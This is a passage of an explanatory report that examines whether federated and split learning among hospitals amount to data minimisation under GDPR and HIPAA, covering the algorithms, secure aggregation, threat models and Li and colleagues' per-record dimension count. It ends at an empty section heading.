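# Data minimisation in federated and split learning for healthcare, and its limits as a privacy measure

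## Data minimisation and the two ways hospitals train a model together

Data minimisation is the principle in data protection law that an organisation should collect and use no more personal data than it needs for its purpose. Federated learning and split learning let several organisations, such as hospitals, train one machine learning model together while each keeps its records on its own computers. In federated learning a hospital sends out changes to the model, while in split learning it sends out a partly processed version of each record. Engineers often present both methods as data minimisation built into the design, but how far this is true depends on what can be learned from the data the hospitals send.

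### The principle in law

Article 5(1)(c) of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose of the processing. The amount of data allowed therefore depends on the purpose. A hospital may need a dozen facts about a patient to send a bill and several thousand to predict a readmission. The same article also bars an organisation from reusing data in a way incompatible with the purpose it collected them for (with some latitude for scientific research), and from keeping them in identifiable form for longer than that purpose requires.

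American health law has a similar rule. The privacy regulations under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) apply to "covered entities", which include most hospitals. When they use, disclose or request patient data, they must "make reasonable efforts to limit protected health information to the minimum necessary" for the purpose (Code of Federal Regulations, 2005). The HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Minimum Necessary Requirement*, the US health department's guidance on the rule, lists exceptions, including a doctor's request for a record to treat someone and any use the patient has authorised. The rule can apply to research, but a hospital may then rely on a researcher's word about how much data is the minimum, if doing so is reasonable and the researcher has documentation from an ethics or privacy board.

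Computer scientists have had to turn data minimisation into something they can apply to a training pipeline. *SoK* (Staab, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025), a survey of minimisation techniques in machine learning, defines it as any change to the data that reduces the information some adversary can see. Because the definition depends on the adversary, a technique can minimise what a cloud provider learns without limiting what someone who later obtains the finished model can learn.

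### Why hospitals do not simply pool their records

The medical case for joint training is that no single healthcare organisation sees enough variety in its patients or clinical practice to represent the general population, so a model trained at one site may do badly at another (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2023, *Split Learning for Distributed Collaborative Training of Deep Learning Models*). The records that would fix this are spread across many health systems, which, as Boutros (2026) notes in *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning*, cannot easily combine them.

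Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues (2018), in *Split learning for health*, name three obstacles to sharing data: institutions do not trust each other, rules such as HIPAA restrict what they can share, and patients have given only limited consent. The problem is worst for small centres. A local clinic that screens for eye disease collects few images and may also have too few specialists to read them. In other cases, a patient's scans are at a radiology centre and their tissue results are at a pathology laboratory, and a good diagnosis needs both.

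There is some evidence that hospitals can benefit from training a model together without pooling their data. In *Split Learning for collaborative deep learning in healthcare*, Poirot, Vepakomma and colleagues (2019) divided 9,000 retinal photographs, and separately 156,535 chest X-rays, among 1 to 50 simulated participants. Models trained by split learning performed as well with many participants as with one centre holding all the data. Models that participants trained alone performed markedly worse once the data were divided among more than two participants.

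### Networks, parameters and gradients

A neural network is a long formula that turns an input, such as a patient's record written as numbers, into an output, such as the probability that the patient will go home tomorrow. Each layer of the formula takes a list of numbers, computes many weighted sums of them, applies a simple curve or threshold to each sum, and passes the results to the next layer. The network's parameters are the weights and a few constants added to the sums.

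One of the networks that Li and colleagues built makes this prediction for patients of Vanderbilt University Medical Center. It takes 2,808 numbers per patient. Its first layer turns them into 64 numbers, the next two layers produce 32 each, and the last produces one. The first layer therefore computes 64 weighted sums of the 2,808 numbers, which requires 64 × 2,808 = 179,712 weights. The layer uses the same weights for every patient, but its 64 outputs differ from patient to patient.

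Training starts from random weights and corrects them. For each patient in the training data there is a label, the true outcome, and a loss, a number that measures how far the prediction fell from the label. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry is the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter went up slightly. Moving every parameter a little way against its gradient lowers the loss. With $w$ for the parameters, $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss and $\eta$ for a small step size, the learning rate, one step is

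$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w}$$

Backpropagation, the usual way to calculate gradients, starts at the last layer and works back. To calculate the gradient for one layer's weights, a computer needs only the values that passed through that layer on the forward pass and the gradient at the layer's output. Split learning works because a computer can do this without the rest of the network. Both split and federated learning pose a privacy risk because layer outputs and gradients are calculated from patient records and carry some of the records' content.

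### One round of federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced federated learning at Google for mobile phones. Hospitals are an easier setting, which Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, call "cross-silo". It typically involves 2 to 100 organisations that are almost always online, whereas a phone system may have billions of devices that connect and disconnect. Both settings use the same algorithm, federated averaging.

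A round $t$ begins when the server sends the current weights $w_t$ to the clients. (On phones it picks a random fraction of them; with a handful of hospitals it can use all.) Each client $k$ then trains the whole network on its own records, in small batches $b$, and repeats the step

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \nabla \ell(w; b)$$

where $\nabla \ell(w; b)$ is the gradient of the loss on that batch. If the client holds $n_k$ records, uses batches of size $B$ and goes through its records $E$ times, it takes $E n_k / B$ such steps. It sends the weights it ends up with, $w^k_{t+1}$, to the server. The server averages what it receives, giving each client a say in proportion to its share of the $n$ records:

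$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n} \, w^k_{t+1}$$

It then returns $w_{t+1}$ to everyone, and the next round starts.

Suppose one hospital has 9,000 records and another has 1,000, and each makes five passes over its data in batches of 100. The large hospital takes 450 steps and the small one takes 50. If a weight ends at 0.50 in the large hospital and 0.30 in the small one, the new shared value is 0.9 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.48.

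A client reveals about as much to the server by sending changed weights as by sending a gradient. If the client takes a single step on all its records, it returns the weights $w_t - \eta g_k$, where $g_k$ is its gradient. The server knows the starting weights $w_t$ and the learning rate $\eta$, so it can subtract and divide to get $g_k$ exactly. After many local steps, the same calculation gives the sum of many gradients, each taken at slightly different weights, which is a less precise record of the data. In this report, "model update" means either changed weights or a gradient.

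Every round starts from a common model because averaging the weights of separately trained networks doesn't work when they start from different weights. McMahan and colleagues tested this with two networks trained to read handwritten digits, each on its own 600 images. Averaging their weights produced a bad model when the networks had started from different random weights, but when they had started from the same weights, the average had a lower loss on the full training set than either network. The result still only approximates training on pooled records, and the approximation gets harder when hospitals differ in their patients or equipment.

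### One step of split learning

Gupta and Raskar (2018), in *Distributed learning of deep neural network over multiple agents*, instead split the network in two. The client keeps the first layers, up to the cut layer, and the server keeps the rest. If $h$ is the client's part, with weights $w^c$, and $f$ is the server's part, with weights $w^s$, the whole network computes $f(h(x))$ for a record $x$. Training on one record goes as follows, though in practice clients send a batch at a time.

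1. The client runs the record through its own layers and gets $z = h(x)$. This list of numbers is the smashed data. In the Vanderbilt network, which Li and colleagues cut after the first layer, it is the 64 numbers described above.
2. The client sends $z$ to the server and, in the basic version, the label $y$ with it.
3. The server finishes the prediction, computes the loss $\mathcal{L}(f(z), y)$ and corrects its own weights: $w^s \leftarrow w^s - \eta \, \partial \mathcal{L} / \partial w^s$.
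4. The server sends back $\partial \mathcal{L} / \partial z$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the smashed data.
5. The client carries the gradient back through its own layers by the chain rule and corrects its weights: $w^c \leftarrow w^c - \eta \, \partial \mathcal{L} / \partial w^c$.

Split learning yields the same network as ordinary training on one machine, given the same starting weights and the same order of records. Gupta and Raskar showed this by induction, using the fact that applying the layers in two places gives the same output as applying them in one, and the chain rule gives the same gradients.

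With several hospitals, the argument holds only if they take turns. Each hospital must start from the client weights the previous one finished with. Gupta and Raskar offer two ways to transfer these weights. The hospitals can send them directly to each other in encrypted form, or they can leave an encrypted file with the server or a third party for the next hospital to download and decrypt. Either way, every participating hospital ends up with the client layers.

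Split learning appeals to small clinics because the server does most of the computation. In a comparison on a standard set of everyday images with 100 clients, Vepakomma and colleagues report a computing load per client of 0.15 teraflops for split learning and 29.4 for federated learning. A client in federated learning sends a copy of the model each round, regardless of how many records it has, while a client in split learning sends intermediate results for every record on every pass through the data. Split learning therefore needs less communication when each client has fewer records. In a second test, on a larger network with 100 clients, each client needed 6 gigabytes of communication for split learning and 3 for federated learning. With 500 clients, and so fewer records each, split learning needed 1.2 gigabytes per client and federated learning 2.4.

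### Keeping the labels, and averaging the client layers

The label is often the most sensitive item in a medical record, since it may be the diagnosis. In a variant of split learning that Vepakomma and colleagues call U-shaped, the label stays with the client, which holds the first and last few layers of the model while the server holds only the middle. The client sends its smashed data (the output of its first layers) to the server, which runs them through the middle layers and returns the result. The client then makes the prediction and computes the loss, and the gradients travel the same path in reverse. The server never receives a label, but it does receive gradients that the client computed using the label.

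Taking turns is slow, because all hospitals but one sit idle. Thapa, Chamikara and colleagues (2020), in *SplitFed*, removed the queue by borrowing the averaging step from federated learning. All clients run their layers at once and send their smashed data to a main server, which processes each client's data and returns the gradients. Each client updates its own copy of the client layers and sends the new weights to a second machine, the fed server. The fed server averages them,

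$$w^c \leftarrow \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n} \, w^c_k$$

and returns the average to all clients for the next round. In the version that Thapa and colleagues call SplitFedV1, the main server also averages its own layers over the clients. In SplitFedV2 it works through the clients' smashed data in random order and updates one set of server layers as it goes. Both versions can run with the labels shared or with a U-shaped cut.

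The main server holds smashed data and the fed server holds the weights that produced them, so anyone with access to both could learn far more than from either alone. Li and colleagues, who use SplitFedV1 as the default in their experiments, say that the fed server must be a trustworthy third party that does not collude with the main server. Thapa and colleagues mention that the main server could instead average the weights without reading them by using homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on numbers while they stay encrypted. They also add random noise at the client, in the manner of differential privacy, which sets a mathematical limit on how much one record can change the output.

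### What the server receives

| Design | From each hospital | Labels | Weights the server can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | Updated weights of the whole network, once a round | Stay at the hospital | All |
| Federated averaging with secure aggregation | Nothing readable on its own; only the sum over hospitals | Stay at the hospital | All, as an average |
| Basic split learning | Smashed data for every record, on every pass | Sent | Server layers |
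| U-shaped split learning | Smashed data for every record, and gradients from the hospital's last layers | Stay at the hospital | Middle layers |
| SplitFed, main server | Smashed data for every record | Sent, unless the cut is U-shaped | Server layers |
| SplitFed, fed server | Updated weights of the client layers, once a round | Not sent | Client layers |

Secure aggregation, in the second row, is a cryptographic protocol that gives the server the total of the clients' updates without revealing any individual update. It is an addition to federated learning, so a hospital joining a federated project should not assume it is included.

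The sources disagree slightly about the last column. Li and colleagues describe split learning as a design in which neither side knows the whole network's architecture or weights. In Gupta and Raskar's original protocol, however, the server designs the network and sends the first client a description of the layers to build, so it knows the architecture of the client's layers and lacks only their weights. Knowing the architecture would considerably help an attacker who wants to imitate those layers.

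### Who might attack, and what they might learn

Hospitals that keep their records on site must still place some trust in the server, as McMahan and colleagues acknowledged in the paper that introduced federated learning. How much trust they need depends on what the server's operator is willing to do, which security researchers describe using standard cases.

An honest-but-curious server, as Avent and colleagues define it, can inspect every message it receives but cannot tamper with the training, so it still averages correctly or returns correct gradients. Examples are a cloud provider whose employee reads the messages, or one whose logs are later stolen. A malicious server can also depart from the protocol, so a design that protects against an honest-but-curious server may not protect against it. It might send hospitals altered weights, or gradients unrelated to the prediction task, chosen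 to make their replies reveal more.

Clients can also be curious or malicious, and they can collude by sharing what they know with the server or with other clients. Avent and colleagues suggest that among organisations the threat from fellow participants may matter more than the threat from outsiders, because often only the participants receive the final model. Having few participants increases the risk. If two hospitals train together by federated averaging, each can subtract its own contribution from the new shared model to work out the other's update, provided it knows the record counts. Secure aggregation doesn't prevent this. With ten hospitals, nine would have to collude to work out the tenth's update.

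In split learning, one colluding hospital can be enough for the server to decode the smashed data. The hospitals pass the client layers from one to the next, so any of them can give the server the weights it lacks. Gupta and Raskar acknowledge that a server with the client's current weights can build a decoder.

The usual terms for what an attacker might learn come from work on finished models, and NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sets them out in its catalogue of attacks on machine learning. Reconstruction means recovering an individual's data from information that was meant to be an aggregate. In joint training, the attacker starts with an update or a set of smashed data and might recover a recognisable X-ray or a list of a patient's diagnoses. How close a copy must be to count as a reconstruction is one of the open questions that Staab and colleagues list.

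Membership inference is a less demanding attack, in which the attacker already has all or much of a person's record and wants to know whether it was in the training data. The answer can reveal a diagnosis. NIST gives the example of a medical study of patients with a rare disease, where learning that someone is in the data reveals that they have the disease. If the attacker can see one hospital's update separately from the others, a positive answer also links the person to that hospital.

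Attribute inference lies between the two. The attacker knows some of a person's details, such as age, postcode and dates of admission, and uses the model or the messages to work out a sensitive one, such as HIV status. In basic split learning, the hospital sends each patient's label to the server. If that label is the diagnosis, the attacker only has to work out which patient it belongs to.

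## The argument that the architecture itself minimises data

Engineers have presented federated learning as data minimisation since *Federated Optimization* (Konečný, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) called it "a direct application of the principle of focused collection or data minimization". The paper took the principle from a 2012 White House report on consumer privacy. The survey by Avent and colleagues, edited by Kairouz and McMahan (2019), repeated the claim in its abstract and added that the method can reduce many of the "systemic privacy risks" of centralised training. In 2023 Li and colleagues extended the claim to split learning in almost the same words.

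Federated and split learning need different arguments because they withhold different information. A federated update combines all of a hospital's records into one list of numbers, whereas the smashed data sent in split learning keep the records separate but may leave out part of each one.

### What the data processing inequality proves

Konečný and colleagues wrote that updates "will never contain more information than the raw training data", which is a theorem, and that they "will generally contain much less", which is an expectation about typical cases.

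The theorem is the data processing inequality, which says that processing data cannot add information about where they came from. It uses mutual information, written $I(A;B)$, which measures how much knowing $B$ reduces uncertainty about $A$. Let $S$ be anything an attacker might want to know about a patient, $X$ the hospital's records and $U$ its update. The hospital computes $U$ from $X$, the shared weights (treated here as fixed) and some random choices, such as the order of the batches. To someone who already has $X$, the update therefore says nothing new about $S$, so $I(S;U \mid X) = 0$. The information that $X$ and $U$ jointly carry about $S$ can be divided in two ways:

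$$I(S;X) + I(S;U \mid X) = I(S;U) + I(S;X \mid U)$$

The second term on the left is zero and the last term on the right cannot be negative, so $I(S;U) \le I(S;X)$.

The inequality holds for any network, and for smashed data as well as updates, because the hospital computes both from its records. It therefore gives no reason to prefer one design to the other. It is also a weak limit, because an update can still contain everything in the records. A hospital could scramble its records by a reversible rule, send them all to the server and still satisfy the inequality. Repeated rounds add to the problem, because each update is a new calculation on the same records, and several together can reveal more than any one of them.

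Konečný and colleagues supported the second statement mainly by comparing sizes. An update is orders of magnitude smaller than a large collection of videos on a phone, and it stays the same size however many videos the owner adds. They also described the update, "informally", as the minimum needed to improve the model. They did not measure how much information updates contain, and they acknowledged that some might contain private information.

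The argument that model updates are smaller than the underlying data works for a hospital with a large archive of scans, but less well for one with short records. The first layer of the Vanderbilt network has 64 weights for each number in a patient's record, so a clinic with fewer than 64 patients would send more numbers in one update than its records contain.

Even a small part of an update can reveal private information. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a phone keyboard whose network has one input for each word in the vocabulary. The weights attached to a word get a non-zero gradient only if the user typed that word, so the server can tell which words the user recently typed. A medical network with one input per diagnosis code would behave the same way. If the code for a rare disease had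 a non-zero gradient, the server would know that at least one of the hospital's patients has the disease.

### Four practices

Later work focuses less on information theory and more on how an organisation handles data. The 2023 review *Advancing Differential Privacy* divides data minimisation into four practices. Focused collection means gathering only the data required for a specific computation, and early aggregation means combining people's data as soon as possible. Access controls limit who can see data at each stage. Minimal retention means discarding collected and processed data as soon as possible.

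| Practice | Federated learning | Split learning |
|---|---|---|
| Focused collection | The hospital sends an update to one model | The hospital sends the output of layers trained for one task |
| Early aggregation | The hospital combines its records before sending, and the server averages across hospitals | None for smashed data, which stay separate for each record |
| Access controls | The operator can restrict analysts to the averages | The operator can restrict access to smashed data and labels |
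| Minimal retention | The server can delete an update after averaging | The server can delete smashed data after returning the gradient |

The architecture itself provides only the first practice and, in federated learning, the second. The other two depend on the server's operator. Federated averaging does not stop a server from saving every update, and a hospital cannot check from its side of the connection whether the server does so. Konečný and colleagues wrote only that it is "natural" to design a system that does not store updates for longer than it needs them.

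The designs differ most in early aggregation. In split learning, any protection for a patient must come from what the client's layers remove from that patient's record.

### How secure aggregation works

Secure aggregation takes early aggregation further by hiding each hospital's update from the server and revealing only the total. In the protocol that Bonawitz and colleagues designed for phones, each pair of clients agrees on a random number, called a mask, which one client adds to its value and the other subtracts from its own. The arithmetic wraps round at a fixed limit, as hours do on a clock, so a masked value is equally likely to be any number below the limit.

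Suppose hospitals A, B and C have the values 12, 30 and 7 for one weight, and the arithmetic wraps round at 100. A and B agree on the mask 45, A and C on 81, and B and C on 23. In each pair, the hospital that comes first in the alphabet adds the mask.

- A sends 12 + 45 + 81 = 138, which wraps round to 38.
- B sends 30 − 45 + 23 = 8.
- C sends 7 − 81 − 23 = −97, which wraps round to 3.

The server adds 38, 8 and 3 and gets 49, which is also the sum of 12, 30 and 7, because each mask is added once and subtracted once, so the masks cancel. The server can't learn anything about A's value from A's message alone, because every value from 0 to 99 was equally likely to produce 38.

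A real update has many thousands of values, which the hospitals first scale and round to whole numbers. Instead of exchanging a mask for every value, each pair of hospitals agrees on a short secret seed, and both expand it into the same long list of random-looking numbers. The server can calculate the weighted average from just the sum of the updates, each multiplied by its hospital's record count, and the sum of the record counts. With 1,024 clients and about a million parameters, Bonawitz and colleagues put the data traffic at 1.73 times the traffic without masks.

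Masks do not fully cancel when a client drops out. If C's connection fails after the hospitals have agreed on their masks, the messages from A and B add up to 46, although their values add up to 42. To allow for this, each client splits its mask secrets into shares in advance and gives one to every other client, so that a large enough group can rebuild a missing client's masks. A and B send their shares to the server, which works out that C's masks contributed 104, or 4 after wrapping round, and subtracts it.

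This repair creates a new risk, because C's message may be late rather than lost. If it arrives after the repair, the server can take the 3 that C sent, add back 81 and 23, and get C's value, 7. Each client therefore adds a second mask of its own, which it also splits into shares. The server can request shares of C's paired masks if C dropped out, or of C's own mask if C finished, but honest clients never give it both.

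More clients are needed to rebuild a secret when the server is less trustworthy. More than half is enough against an honest-but-curious server. The threshold rises to two-thirds if the server may misreport who dropped out, and to four-fifths if it can also read some clients' memory. With three hospitals, either of the higher thresholds requires all three, so one failed connection would stop the round. A small consortium also has advantages. Rebuilding masks is a major bottleneck with very large numbers of users, according to *LightSecAgg* (2021), but not with ten. Hospitals can also check each other's encryption keys directly, whereas phones have to rely on the server to pass keys on correctly.

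Secure aggregation limits the server to methods built from sums, as Wang, Charles and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization*. A consortium that wanted to take the median of the hospitals' updates, so that one faulty update could not distort the result, would have to approximate it through several rounds of summing. The sum can also reveal something about patients, particularly when few hospitals contribute.

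Secure aggregation cannot hide smashed data from the server in split learning. To make a prediction for a patient, the server has to run that patient's smashed data through its own layers, and it cannot do this with a sum over several patients. In SplitFed, secure aggregation could still protect the client weights that hospitals send to the fed server.

### Compression, depth and hidden layers in split learning

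Vepakomma and colleagues proposed split learning for health data because it lets hospitals keep their raw records and the details of their models private. One configuration is for patients whose scans and tissue results are held at different centres. Each centre runs its own first layers on its own data, and the server joins each patient's two outputs into one list. Neither centre sees the other's records, although they still have to match up their patients. The experiments measured accuracy, computing and communication but did not test what smashed data reveal, so the argument for privacy was based on the hospitals not sending their records or model details.

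Li and colleagues argue the case more fully, describing the client's layers as a compressor that keeps the features useful for the task and discards the rest. In the Vanderbilt network, for example, the first layer reduces 2,808 numbers to 64. Even an attacker who knew all the weights would have at most 64 equations for 2,808 unknowns, and many different sets of inputs would fit them equally well. But real records follow patterns, and an attacker who knows what they usually look like can rule out most of the alternatives.

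Client layers can expand the data instead of compressing it. The abdominal CT images in the same study are 28 by 28 pixels in greyscale, or 784 numbers each. The client's layers turn each image into 16 grids of 12 by 12, so the hospital sends 2,304 numbers, almost three times as many as in the image. By the data processing inequality, the larger list contains no more information than the image, but there is little reason to expect it to contain much less.

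Li and colleagues argue that a deeper cut should help because, according to information bottleneck theory, the output of deeper layers contains more information about the label and less about the original input. The data processing inequality guarantees part of this, since no layer can restore information that an earlier one has lost. But it doesn't guarantee that any layer loses much, and a layer that gives a different output for every record in the data could in principle lose nothing.

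Researchers dispute whether training makes networks discard information in this way. In some experiments, the effect appeared with S-shaped activation functions but not with the simple threshold used in the Vanderbilt network, and the results also depend on the method used to estimate mutual information. The loss function gives no direct reason to expect the effect, because it penalises wrong predictions but does not penalise a layer for passing on irrelevant details.

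The bottleneck argument has a further problem in medicine. Even if the theory is right, deeper layers discard information that is irrelevant to the task, which is not necessarily the information that is sensitive. They also concentrate information about the label, which may be the diagnosis. A hospital that chose a U-shaped design to keep its labels private could therefore reveal more about them by cutting the network at a later layer.

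Moving the cut deeper also gives the client more work, but how much more depends on the network. In the image networks, the client has about 1% of the parameters and does about a fifth of the computing, so a deeper cut would lose much of the saving in computing that attracts small clinics. In the Vanderbilt network, the first layer already accounts for more than 95% of the computing, so the hospital could add the second layer with little extra computing and send 32 numbers per patient instead of 64.

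The last argument is that the server does not have the client's layers. In plain federated learning, the server has the whole network and the update computed from it, so it can search for records that would produce that update. In split learning, it has the smashed data but not the weights that produced them, so it doesn't even have the 64 equations. Li and colleagues conclude that computing an exact inverse would be "quite challenging".

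This argument is probably the strongest of the three when the server acts alone, but it fails if one hospital gives the server the weights. The weights are also easier to infer than a random encryption key, because they are trained using gradients that the server sends, for a task the server knows. An attacker can do harm without an exact inverse, since an approximate copy of a scan or a list of diagnoses may be enough.

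### What the hospitals no longer have to hand over

The better argument for both designs is that hospital records, once pooled, could be reused for other purposes. Sadilek, Liu and colleagues (2021) argue in *Privacy-first health research with federated learning* that an update is focused on one task, while raw data would serve many. A company that received a million patient charts to predict readmissions could later use them to study drug prices or look up an individual patient. It could do much less with old updates to a readmission model.

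Sadilek and colleagues also tested whether researchers need the pooled records at all, by repeating eight published health studies with the data divided among simulated participants. One model predicted deaths in hospital from intensive care records. When trained on pooled records, it had a 0.780 probability of ranking a random patient who died as higher-risk than a random survivor. When trained on records divided among 20 groups, the probability was 0.777. Most of the other results were also close. The main exception was a tuberculosis study, where the estimated association between HIV and disease outside the lungs fell from 1.16 with pooled data to 0.15 with data divided by centre. Sadilek and colleagues attribute this to an under-specified statistical problem.

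In Li and colleagues' experiments, pooled training was best on all five datasets, usually by a small margin. The gap was clearest for blood cell images, where accuracy was 93.8% with pooled data, 91.7% with federated learning and 90.7% with split learning. Data minimisation limits data to what a purpose requires, so if hospitals can train a nearly equivalent model without a central copy of the records, it is hard to argue that they need one.

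Avoiding a central copy of the records also limits the damage from a security breach. Someone who breaks into the server finds the model and whatever messages the operator has stored, but not the charts of ten hospitals. The hospitals' own systems remain exposed, as before. The server's staff have no raw records to browse, and a hospital that leaves the project doesn't need to get its patients' records removed from a central database.

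The architecture's limit on what data can be used for is less secure than its limit on copying. Whoever designs the model decides the purpose of an update, so a hospital that runs any training code it receives leaves that decision to the server's operator. A malicious operator could request an update to a model that predicts something other than what was agreed. To prevent this, the hospital has to inspect the task before running it.

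Researchers have studied data minimisation less than its place in the law might suggest. Borovits, Tamburri and Van Den Heuvel (2026), in *Privacy Engineering*, reviewed 90 studies published between 2018 and 2025 and found none whose primary subject was data minimisation and purpose limitation. Systematic evaluations were especially uncommon outside designs that process data near its source.

### Minimising data and anonymising results

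A project can limit who sees patient data during training and still produce a model that reveals something about a patient. Wang and colleagues therefore distinguish two classes of privacy technique. Data minimisation techniques, such as secure aggregation, reduce what each party can access during the computation. Data anonymisation techniques, mainly differential privacy, limit what the result reveals about any individual.

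Limiting who can see the data and limiting what the trained model reveals are separate protections, and either can exist without the other. Ten hospitals could use secure aggregation correctly and still publish a model that has memorised the record of a patient with a rare disease. They could instead pool all their records in one database, train with strong differential privacy and publish a model that reveals almost nothing about any patient, but the database's administrators would still be able to read every record. As *Advancing Differential Privacy* notes, differential privacy does not cover where an organisation stores data or who has access to them.

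The review describes an ideal in which each person learns only the anonymised result that their role requires. An analyst deciding whether a model is good enough to release may only need to know whether its accuracy passed a threshold, and so would see neither the training data nor the model's weights. Ordinary federated learning falls well short of this ideal because every hospital receives the full weights in every round.

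Because the two aims differ, some of the method's developers now define it differently. Under the 2019 survey's definition, each client's raw data stay where they are and clients send only focused updates for immediate aggregation. In *Federated Learning in Practice*, Daly, Eichner and colleagues (2024) instead define federated learning by participants' control over their data, over which computations may use those data, and over how far those computations anonymise the results. They add that the term "federated learning" has never been enough to describe a system's privacy.

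Daly and colleagues' account of how the practice developed shows why they wanted a new definition. From 2017 to 2020, systems kept data on the device and aggregated updates quickly, but gave no formal guarantee of anonymity. From 2021 to 2024, some systems added secure aggregation, differential privacy or both, but users still could not verify what the server did. From 2025, the goal is to allow data to be on a device or in the cloud, provided that participants can verify which computations have access to it and can revoke that access.

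Google has since built a system of this kind for its Android keyboard. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that phones upload their raw training data in encrypted form and that only published programs running in secure hardware can process the data. The system would not count as federated learning under the 2019 definition, because the raw data leave the phone.

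## Counting the dimensions revealed per patient

Li and colleagues compared how much federated and split learning reveal by counting the numbers that reach the server for each patient record. Their study, published in the proceedings of a 2023 medical informatics symposium, mostly tests whether split learning works as well as the alternatives, and the count is a short part of it.

### Five datasets and five simulated hospitals

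Three of the five datasets contain images. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2021) shrank medical images to 28 by 28 pixels in *MedMNIST v2* so that researchers could test methods with little computing power. From this collection, Li and colleagues took PathMNIST (patches of colon tissue, sorted by the model into nine types), OrganAMNIST (slices of abdominal CT scans showing 11 organs) and BloodMNIST (single blood cells of eight types).

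The other two datasets are health records. eICU is a public collection of intensive care records, used here to predict whether a patient will return to intensive care within 15 days. The model uses diagnoses, laboratory tests, medications, physical examinations and treatments. The last dataset, used for the next-day discharge prediction, covers adults who stayed in Vanderbilt's hospital in 2019.

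One patient can have several records in these datasets. The 34,581 training images in OrganAMNIST come from 115 CT scans, about 300 per scan. Li and colleagues describe the Vanderbilt data as 26,283 patients, but *AI predicts 24 hour hospital discharge* (VUMC News, 2021), which covers the project behind the data, refers to more than 26,000 hospital stays, so someone who went into hospital twice may appear twice. A count per record can therefore understate what a project reveals about one person, by a factor of about 300 for the CT images.

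Li and colleagues divided each training set at random among five clients, trained for 50 passes over the data, and repeated each experiment with five random seeds. The table gives accuracy for the image tasks and the area under the precision-recall curve for the record tasks. This area summarises how well a model finds the true cases without raising false alarms (1 is perfect).

| Dataset | Pooled | Federated | Split |
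|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST | 83.5% | 82.3% | 81.3% |
| OrganAMNIST | 87.7% | 86.9% | 85.4% |
| BloodMNIST | 93.8% | 91.7% | 90.7% |
| eICU | 0.639 | 0.638 | 0.633 |
| Vanderbilt | 0.790 | 0.788 | 0.784 |

The study calls the difference between federated and split learning "almost negligible", and usually below 1%. That is fair for four of the datasets, but on OrganAMNIST split learning was 1.5 percentage points behind federated learning, and the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. On eICU, split learning did slightly better than federated learning on the two other measures. The pooled figures are the model's best results on the test data at any point in training, so they slightly overstate the performance of pooled training.

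Li and colleagues also varied the number of clients and the number of records per client on the Vanderbilt data. Both methods improved as either number rose, and their results stayed close throughout.

The random division probably made joint training look easier than it would be in practice, because each simulated hospital had a similar mix of cases, while the mix at real hospitals varies. With the CT data, a random division would also scatter the slices of one scan across all five simulated hospitals, so they would share patients.

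### How much computing the hospital saves

Clients did much less computing with split learning on the image tasks. In federated learning, a client with colour images trains about 235,000 parameters and needs about 7.6 million arithmetic operations to run one image through the network. In split learning, it holds 2,832 parameters and needs 1.7 million operations, 77% fewer.

Split learning saved clients almost no computation on the health records. A Vanderbilt client needed 179,904 operations per record in split learning and 186,369 in federated learning, a saving of 3.5%. The eICU client holds 1,556,475 of the network's 1,558,556 parameters, because its part of the network has to turn each kind of medical event into a sequence and then relate the events to one another. The server has only two small layers at the end. Li and colleagues could not estimate the operations for eICU because the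 records vary in length, but a clinic with weak computers would have to train nearly the whole network with either method.

### The formula and its thresholds

For the privacy comparison, Li and colleagues assume that risk is proportional to the number of dimensions revealed, where a dimension is one numerical value. They call this simplified model "by no means a rigorous measure of data privacy" and offer it as a baseline for others to refine. (One number can reveal far more about a patient than another, so the assumption is a strong one.)

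Let $N$ be the number of parameters in the whole network, $n$ the number of records at one hospital and $d$ the number of values in the smashed data for one record. In each round of federated learning, the hospital sends $N$ values that it has calculated from all $n$ records together. The average per record is

$$\frac{N}{n}$$

In split learning the hospital sends $d$ values for every record, however many records it has. Federated learning therefore reveals fewer dimensions per record when

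$$\frac{N}{n} < d, \quad \text{or} \quad n > \frac{N}{d}$$

For the Vanderbilt network, $N$ is 186,049 and $d$ is 64, so the threshold is 2,907 records. A hospital with 1,000 records would reveal 186 dimensions per record in federated learning and 64 in split learning. With 10,000 records, the federated figure would fall to 19 and the split figure would stay at 64.

Li and colleagues treat thresholds of 102 records for the image datasets, 2,907 for Vanderbilt and 12,176 for eICU as the minimum reasonable amount of data for federated learning. They conclude that federated learning suits clients with plenty of data but discourages smaller ones, whose patients would face a higher risk. They recommend split learning for clients such as small oncology practices, which have few patients but may have valuable data on particular diseases.

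The Vanderbilt study's parameter count doesn't match the layers it describes. Layers of 64, 32, 32 and 1 outputs would give 182,945 parameters and a threshold of 2,859, but the study's total of 186,049 matches layers of 64, 64, 32 and 1. The difference is too small to affect the argument.

### How wide the cut layers are

The study does not state the width of the cut layer for eICU or for the images, but its thresholds imply both. Dividing eICU's 1,558,556 parameters by its threshold of 12,176 gives 128. For the images, dividing 235,225 by 102 gives roughly 2,300, which fits the 2,304 values that the client sends for each image as 16 grids of 12 by 12. The grid size follows from the network's code. smart-stats' teaching page *A more realistic convnet example* reproduces MedMNIST's example network, which has the same layers and number of parameters as the study's. Its first two layers each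 trim one pixel from every edge, reducing the image from 28 by 28 to 24 by 24, and a pooling step halves this to 12 by 12.

A colour image in MedMNIST has 3 × 28 × 28 = 2,352 values, and its smashed data are 98% as large. A greyscale CT image has only 784 values, fewer than its smashed data, so the count taken literally would imply that sending the server the raw image is safer than using split learning. Only the Vanderbilt network clearly compresses its input. eICU has no fixed input size to compare with.

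### The count on the study's own data

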